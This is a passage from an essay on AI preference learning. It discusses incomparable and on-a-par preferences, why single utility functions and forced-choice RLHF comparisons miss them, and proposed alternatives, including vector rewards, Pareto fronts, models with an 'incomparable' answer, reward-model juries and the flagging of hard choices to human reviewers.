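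*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a data set in which several people judge the same prompts and explain their choices. The paper reports that existing methods of collecting comparisons failed to capture the diversity of people's preferences. Collecting several people's answers to the same prompt can reveal where they disagree. To identify options that one person cannot rank, researchers also need her answers to the same question on different occasions, and preferably a way for her to say that she can't rank them.

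Circular preferences are a separate problem, because no set of scores can represent them. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) describe Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative to scores. Munos and colleagues train a general preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. The system then looks for a way of responding that no alternative beats more than half of the time. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, and there is no penalty for moving away from the original model, the system gives each response a third of the time.

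A general preference model would also avoid the distortion from A's inferior copy, because it can record a 50% chance that A beats B and a 100% chance that A beats the copy. But it records 50% both when someone is indifferent and when she can't rank the replies. And if the only choices are B and an improved A that beats it 52% of the time, Nash learning without the penalty also gives the improved A every time.

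### When near-ties cost little

If a woman can't rank two replies, giving her either one doesn't go against her preferences. Wang accepts that an arbitrary choice between Lisbon and Barcelona is entirely appropriate, and that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice to the driver. He points out that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without expecting it to detect the hard ones. Many near-ties don't involve a gap, as with the two nearly identical replies about running.

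A more complicated model may also bring little benefit. Koriyama and Liang prove that RLHF, Nash learning and their own method give nearly the same results when people's preferences are close to what one score per response can represent.

Forced comparisons work well for some purposes. The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained at NVIDIA scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test that covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, up from about 70% for earlier models. This is good evidence for tasks such as mathematics and code, where one answer is often plainly better, but much weaker evidence on whether a frank reply should beat a tactful one.

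The defence is weaker when a system makes the same choice for many people. One person loses little by receiving the frank reply, but if a million people receive it because of a lead of 0.095, none of them sees the tactful one. The defence is weaker still when the choice is hard to undo. Sartre's student would have good reason to object if an assistant enlisted him in the Free French because people like him chose to fight 52% of the time. The defence also doesn't cover the tactless reply that won 70% of the time, because the data don't show that pair to be a near-tie.

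To test whether forced choices do harm, researchers could train two assistants on comparisons of the same responses. One assistant's labellers would have to pick a winner, while the other's could also say that the responses were equal or that they couldn't rank them. Weeks later, both groups would answer some of the questions again, including some with one response slightly improved. Both assistants would then act for new people, and the researchers would record how often each acted without asking and how often people reversed what it did. If people reversed the first assistant's choices more often, particularly on pairs that the second group had said they couldn't rank, that would be evidence of harm. Benavoli and colleagues used simulated people, and Liu and colleagues took their ties from language models, so neither experiment could measure this.

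## What could replace a single utility function?

If labellers could answer "I can't rank these", a system trained on their answers could not represent that answer with a single utility function. The function gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Researchers have proposed replacements that range from small changes in the mathematics to new accounts of how people form preferences. Each replacement raises the same four questions: what it can represent, how a system could learn it from people, how it chooses when options are unranked, and how much data and computation it needs.

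### One score for each value

A vector-valued reward function gives every action several numbers, one for each value. The frank reply from earlier would score 3 for frankness and 1 for tact, and the system does not have to add the two. Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued for such rewards in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), replying to David Silver and colleagues' claim that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour.

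Separate scores are useful when priorities change. If the woman who judged the replies decides next month that tact matters more, the system can reweight its existing scores without new comparisons.

The simplest way to learn separate scores is to ask about the values one at a time. In *Safe RLHF* (2024), Josef Dai and colleagues had labellers judge which of two responses was more helpful and, separately, which was less harmful. They fitted one model to each set of answers, then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Asking two questions roughly doubles the number of judgements. Other researchers give the labeller a set of weights for the values and ask which option is better under them. Drago, Mussi and colleagues object in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) that a labeller could answer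 only if she could already put a number on how well each option serves each value.

A list of scores doesn't determine which option to choose. A designer can put the values in strict order of priority, or set a limit on one value and maximise another, as Dai and colleagues did. But the usual method is scalarisation, which combines the scores into one number with a weighted sum and so brings back the exchange rate between values.

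Weighted sums also miss some compromises. Suppose one job scores 10 for pay and 0 for free time, a second scores 0 for pay and 10 for free time, and a third scores 4.5 for both. With any weights that add up to 1, the third job gets 4.5 and at least one of the others gets 5 or more. No weighted sum will therefore pick the third job, though many people would. A utility function that multiplies the two scores would pick it, so this is an argument against weighted sums and not against utility functions in general.

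### What a Pareto front leaves out

Pareto optimisation avoids weights. It discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto front. Wang gives the example of research by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues on sharing donated livers across the United States. Sharing over a wider area gives sick patients more equal access, but the organs travel further and deteriorate on the way. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules, recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances, and plotted the front. They left the choice among the rules on the front to policymakers.

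Suppose three rules on such a front lead to 1,000, 1,001 and 1,400 deaths a year, and the difference in access between the best-served and worst-served regions is 20, 15 and 14.9 percentage points. Nearly everyone would prefer the second rule to the third, which allows 399 more deaths to reduce the difference in access by a tenth of a point. Between the first and second rules, one official might be indifferent, while another might find no way to weigh a life against fairer access. The front is the same for both officials, because it shows only how the options score on each value and not how anyone compares them. This is why Wang thinks that a Pareto front doesn't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference or from a clear preference.

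A Pareto front also becomes less useful as the number of values grows. If scores on different values are independent, the chance that one of two random options beats the other on every value is 1 in 2 with two values but only 1 in 512 with ten, so almost every option stays on the front.

### Ranges and conditional rules

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two other representations that allow for gaps. One is an interval-valued utility function, which gives each option a range of numbers. For Sartre's student, the range could run from an option's lowest score to its highest.

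Treating overlapping ranges as ties fails because he would then have no preference between fighting and the slightly improved version of it. Under a more lenient rule, he prefers an option if both ends of its range are higher. But the improved version ranges from 4.6 to 5.9 and staying from 4.4 to 5.6, so he would prefer it to staying, and his gap would disappear. A range of weights, unlike the intervals, preserves the fact that fighting and staying reach the top of their shared range under opposite weights.

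Interval utilities suit cases where the evidence is too thin to assign an option a single number. Thierry Denoeux and Prakash Shenoy (2020) derived them for gambles whose probabilities are only partly known.

Conditional preference networks, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed, store preferences without numbers, as statements about one feature at a time with everything else held equal. A woman looking for a flat might prefer a quiet street to a busy one, and a balcony to no balcony. She might also prefer the ground floor on a quiet street, but a higher floor on a busy one. These four statements imply that her ideal flat is a ground-floor flat with a balcony on a quiet street. They don't rank a flat on a quiet street without a balcony against one on a busy street with a balcony.

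People can answer questions like these easily, because they only have to compare options that differ in one way. But the network would leave the two flats unranked even if she would gladly give up the balcony for some quiet, since it doesn't record how much each feature matters to her. Two options may therefore be unranked only because nobody asked her to compare them. In large networks, working out whether the statements together rank two options can also take an impractical amount of computation.

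### Learning from the answer "incomparable"

Drago and colleagues show how a system could learn separate scores from a single question about two courses of behaviour. The person can say she prefers the first, prefers the second, is indifferent, or finds them incomparable. She might call them incomparable because the question is unclear or because each is better in a different way. The researchers model only the second reason, a conflict between values, and they assume the designer knows how many values are involved.

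They begin with requirements for three extreme cases. If one option is far better on every value, the most likely answer should be a preference for it. If the options have identical scores, the most likely answer should be "indifferent". If each option is far better than the other on some value, the most likely answer should be "incomparable".

Their model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to meet these requirements. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which A beats B on two values. Each answer gets a score:

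- prefer A: (d₁ + d₂) / 2
- prefer B: −(d₁ + d₂) / 2
- indifferent: α
- incomparable: γ × |d₁ − d₂| / √2 + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. α and β set how readily she calls options equal or incomparable, and γ sets how much a conflict between values raises the probability that she answers "incomparable". The table applies the model to pairs of replies, using the settings from the researchers' simulation (α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5).

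| A's lead in frankness | A's lead in tact | Prefers A | Prefers B | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 2 | 2 | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | −2 | 11% | 11% | 31% | 47% |
| 2.2 | −2 | 12% | 10% | 30% | 48% |

The last two rows match the small-improvement argument, because making A slightly franker hardly changes her answers.

The model still has an exchange rate between the values. Among the answers that express a preference, the odds of A against B are exp(d₁ + d₂), which is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the total. The model therefore still contains a single utility function, the sum of the scores, along with a measure of how much the values conflict.

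Fitting the model is harder than fitting Bradley-Terry. A loss function measures how badly a model fits the data, and researchers prefer it to be convex, or bowl-shaped, because any path downhill then leads to the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that meets their requirements for two or more values can have a convex loss. An example from the table may explain why. If she calls two replies incomparable, A may lead by 2 on frankness and trail by 2 on tact, or the reverse. Her answer has a probability of 47% in either case, but only 17% at the midpoint between them, where the replies are equal on both values. With a convex loss, the midpoint between two equally good fits can't be worse than both.

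The theorem covers the case where each value is a weighted sum of known features. In that case, the error of the best possible fit shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. According to the researchers' bound, going from two values to three takes about 3.4 times as many comparisons for the same guaranteed accuracy. If a fitting program gets stuck at a worse solution, the guarantee includes an extra term that doesn't shrink with more data. This term is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", so the guarantee is weakest for those who give that answer most, the people the method is meant to help. With two values, a slower procedure avoids this problem by searching for the best fit piece by piece, but nobody has an efficient procedure for three.

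The most important theorem shows that even a perfect fit to the answers would determine only each option's total score, not its scores on the separate values. Suppose A scores 3 for frankness and 1 for tact, B scores 1 and 3, and γ is 0.5. Every probability would be the same if A scored 4 and 0, B scored 0 and 4, and γ were 0.25. With two values, the only uncertainty is about this scale and about which column of scores is frankness and which is tact. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well. For example, leads of 2, −1 and −1 give the same probabilities as leads of 0, 1.73 and −1.73, because the model depends only on the leads' total and spread, which are the same in both cases.

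A system can still use the results when there are two values. Every plan that is best under some weighting of the learned scores is also best under some weighting of the true ones. But a search using the learned scores may miss some good plans. If the designer assumes a γ twice as large as the true one, trying every weight from 0 to 1 covers only true weights from 0.25 to 0.75. With three values the guarantee becomes approximate for weights far from equal, and with more than three there is almost no guarantee.

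With four values, no setting of γ can also satisfy the original requirements and preserve the model's most basic prediction, that people are more likely to prefer an option that is better in every respect than to call it incomparable. The model can treat an option that is far better on one value and slightly better on the other three as a conflict, because its lead is so uneven.

Drago and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 squares. A simulated expert compared pairs of 20-step walks and cared about reaching a target in one corner and staying near the top row. From 5,000 comparisons in each of ten runs, the program recovered the first goal almost exactly and the second up to a constant. When the expert also wanted to avoid obstacles, the program mixed up the goals, as the theorem predicts. It assigned part of the penalty for obstacles to the other two goals, and the recovered goal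 of staying near the top included a reward for reaching the target.

The expert's answers came from the same model that the program fitted, and the researchers gave the program the right γ. Real people would be a harder test. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants often answered "I don't know" when the arithmetic was difficult, and a program like this one would wrongly count those answers as conflicts between values.

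### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

All these methods describe the preferences a person ends up with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of how she reaches them. She first evaluates the options on each value separately. She then commensurates the values, or works out how they weigh against each other, as far as she can. Finally, she decides using the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

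The woman deciding whether to leave a democracy for a secure country without political freedom has to judge what counts as freedom and security, which takes more than reading a number off a chart. She might give staying 9 for freedom and 3 for security, moving 2 and 8, and moving to another authoritarian country 1 and 7. When she commensurates, comparing the options across both values, she can immediately rank the first foreign country above the second, which scores lower on both. She can't rank it against staying until she thinks about her children and concludes that their security comes first while they are young. She decides to go. If she had reached no conclusion, she might have taken a temporary job abroad and kept her house.

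A weighted sum can also explain the move, if a point of security is worth more than 1.4 points of freedom to her. But it predicts that she will stay abroad after her children have grown up, whereas the reason she gave suggests that she may come home. A more elaborate utility function could take her children's ages into account, but a system would have to see her choose at different stages of her life to learn that function. From her reason, it could learn immediately that their ages matter to her choice.

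This richer model is also harder to learn. Someone who watches her emigrate sees only the final decision. Many combinations of evaluation and weighing could explain it, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem gets worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little. They suggest using language models, which have learned a good deal about how people use words like "helpful" and "fair", to supply rough versions of the concepts. They don't claim that people go through all three stages every time, since much behaviour is habit. Their proposal is a framework for research, and they haven't tested it on people's choices.

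*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, also calls for richer descriptions, which it terms thick models of value. It argues that utility functions and preference rankings can't separate a person's lasting values from passing wants, and that plain text leaves too much open to interpretation. A thick model would give values enough structure for a system to apply them in situations the person never mentioned.

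In a related 2024 study, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman had about 500 Americans talk to a chatbot about how an AI system should answer difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The chatbot drew out the values behind their answers, and participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations. About 89% felt well represented by the process, which is encouraging, but this is not evidence that the values people described would predict choices they would endorse.

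### Handing the choice back

In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang argues that a machine that makes choices for us should leave some decisions to people and should recognise when options are on a par. If the machine is only uncertain, or the options are incomparable, she thinks nothing about the options forbids tossing a coin. If they are on a par, she thinks a coin toss is the wrong way to choose unless there is an outside reason for it, such as saving time.

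This is the basis of her Parity Framework. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes how it might work in recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system flags a hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee works out which values matter most, and its answer settles the case and changes how the system ranks candidates in future.

A range of weights can illustrate this, though Chang's team may build it differently. Suppose a system scores applicants for speed and care, and allows any weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest on care. One applicant scores 8 for speed and 4 for care, and another scores 4 and 8. The careful applicant leads by 6.4 to 5.6 when the weight on speed is 0.4, and the fast one leads by the same margin when it is 0.6, so the system asks the committee. The committee decides that speed matters more in this job, and the system narrows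 the range to between 0.55 and 0.6.

Next week, one applicant scores 7 and 5, and another scores 5 and 6.5. The system would have flagged them to the committee under the old range, but with the new one it picks the faster applicant without telling the committee. The committee should want this if it really made up its mind about speed. But if it chose the earlier fast applicant only because she could start on Monday, the system has learned a value that nobody holds. The system therefore has to check whether the committee meant to commit itself to speed or was just filling a post.

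The design would be useful even if Chang is wrong about parity, since a committee may want to see the same cases if the options are incomparable or it is vague which is better. The main drawback is the time people spend reviewing. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and flags 5% of them, at ten minutes each the reviews take more than eight hours a day. The reviewers may also have no ranking themselves. If they must pick someone anyway, they are in the same position as a labeller who can't report that she is unable to rank two replies.

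The work by Chang's team is at too early a stage to answer these worries. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes a one-year project with simplified "toy" models and a prototype app to help people with their own hard choices, but reports no test results.

### A jury of utility functions

Wang looks for a way to detect hard choices automatically. He starts from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's view that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. They compare someone facing such a choice to a jury whose members each hold one of the permissible rankings.

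Wang's proposal gives an AI agent a jury of this kind, made up of several ordinary reward models that differ only in how they weight the objectives. If all the models rate Lisbon higher, the agent books Lisbon. If they all rate the two holidays equally, it is indifferent. If they disagree, the choice is hard. A small discount on the Lisbon hotel won't bring all the models into agreement, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. The proposal implements the set of utility functions described earlier. Most ensembles in machine learning average their members' answers or take a vote, which would hide the disagreement that Wang wants to detect.

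The design has trouble with ordinary indifference. A shopper who would always exchange one apple for one and a half oranges is indifferent between three apples and four oranges, on the one hand, and one apple and seven oranges, on the other. A jury whose members use different exchange rates will disagree about these bundles and classify the choice as hard, because two weighted sums with different weights can both produce a tie only if the options score the same on every objective. The agent would need to know that this shopper has one exchange rate, or it would need a margin within which it treats options as equal.

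Reward models can also disagree because they have too little data. Designers would need to distinguish this from disagreement caused by a deliberate range of weights, perhaps by checking whether it shrinks with more data. They would also have to decide which weights are permissible, and Wang doesn't give a method for learning the range from people. He presents the idea as a conceptual exploration, says it would probably be slower and more expensive than a single model, and leaves it to others to test.

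An agent that detects a hard choice still needs a way to handle it, and Wang thinks that human review is not enough in many settings. Some agents have no time to wait for a person, so he suggests concentrating on those that make slower or less frequent decisions. A person can sometimes resolve a hard choice by thinking it over until her priorities change, for example until she cares more about architecture than about money. A machine would have to change its own objectives to do the same, and Wang is unsure whether the benefits of allowing that would outweigh the dangers.

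### What a single number does well

None of the alternatives is as compact as a utility function. Twenty yes-or-no features describe about a million options, which make up roughly 550 billion pairs. A weighted sum of the features needs only 20 numbers to rank the options in every pair, including pairs that nobody has compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to move beyond utility functions, but they accept that much of the usefulness of utility functions comes from this compactness, and that a bare list of comparisons would give little guidance in new situations.

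Some objections to a single utility function apply only to reward functions that score each step separately. Such a function can't easily express the value of keeping a promise, because the reward for today's action depends only on today's situation, which may not include a record of the promise. A utility function defined over the whole course of events avoids this problem, though it may be much harder to learn.

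Scoring options with a single number also always produces a decision. A self-driving car has to pick a path at every moment. Wang explains that the standard method adds up weighted penalties for danger, discomfort, slow progress and energy use, and engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests. Nobody claims that the weights are a considered moral judgement about how to distribute risk, but the car can't wait for such a judgement while it is driving.

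Scalar utility is a good approximation when people already trade the values off against each other. Drivers weigh time against distance and scenery every day, and the scores that Barnes and colleagues learned from millions of trips improved the routes people were offered. Scalar utility also has the strongest record with human data. Bradley-Terry reward models are routinely trained on real people's comparisons, while Drago and colleagues' model has been tested only with a simulated expert. Among the alternatives, the main exception to this lack of human data is the use of separate labels for helpfulness and harm.

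Even when a person's preferences have a gap, acting on a single well-chosen utility function need not lead to anything she objects to. The function can match every preference she has and only add some that she doesn't, as the function with equal weights does for Sartre's student.

However, a system that uses such a function can't detect when it is adding a preference, so it can't determine when to ask her. With two values, it could check by computing the weighted sum at both ends of her range of weights, which only doubles a simple calculation. Learning where her range begins and ends is harder, because she would have to tell the system when she has no ranking, and people often give the same answer when they are only unsure of it.
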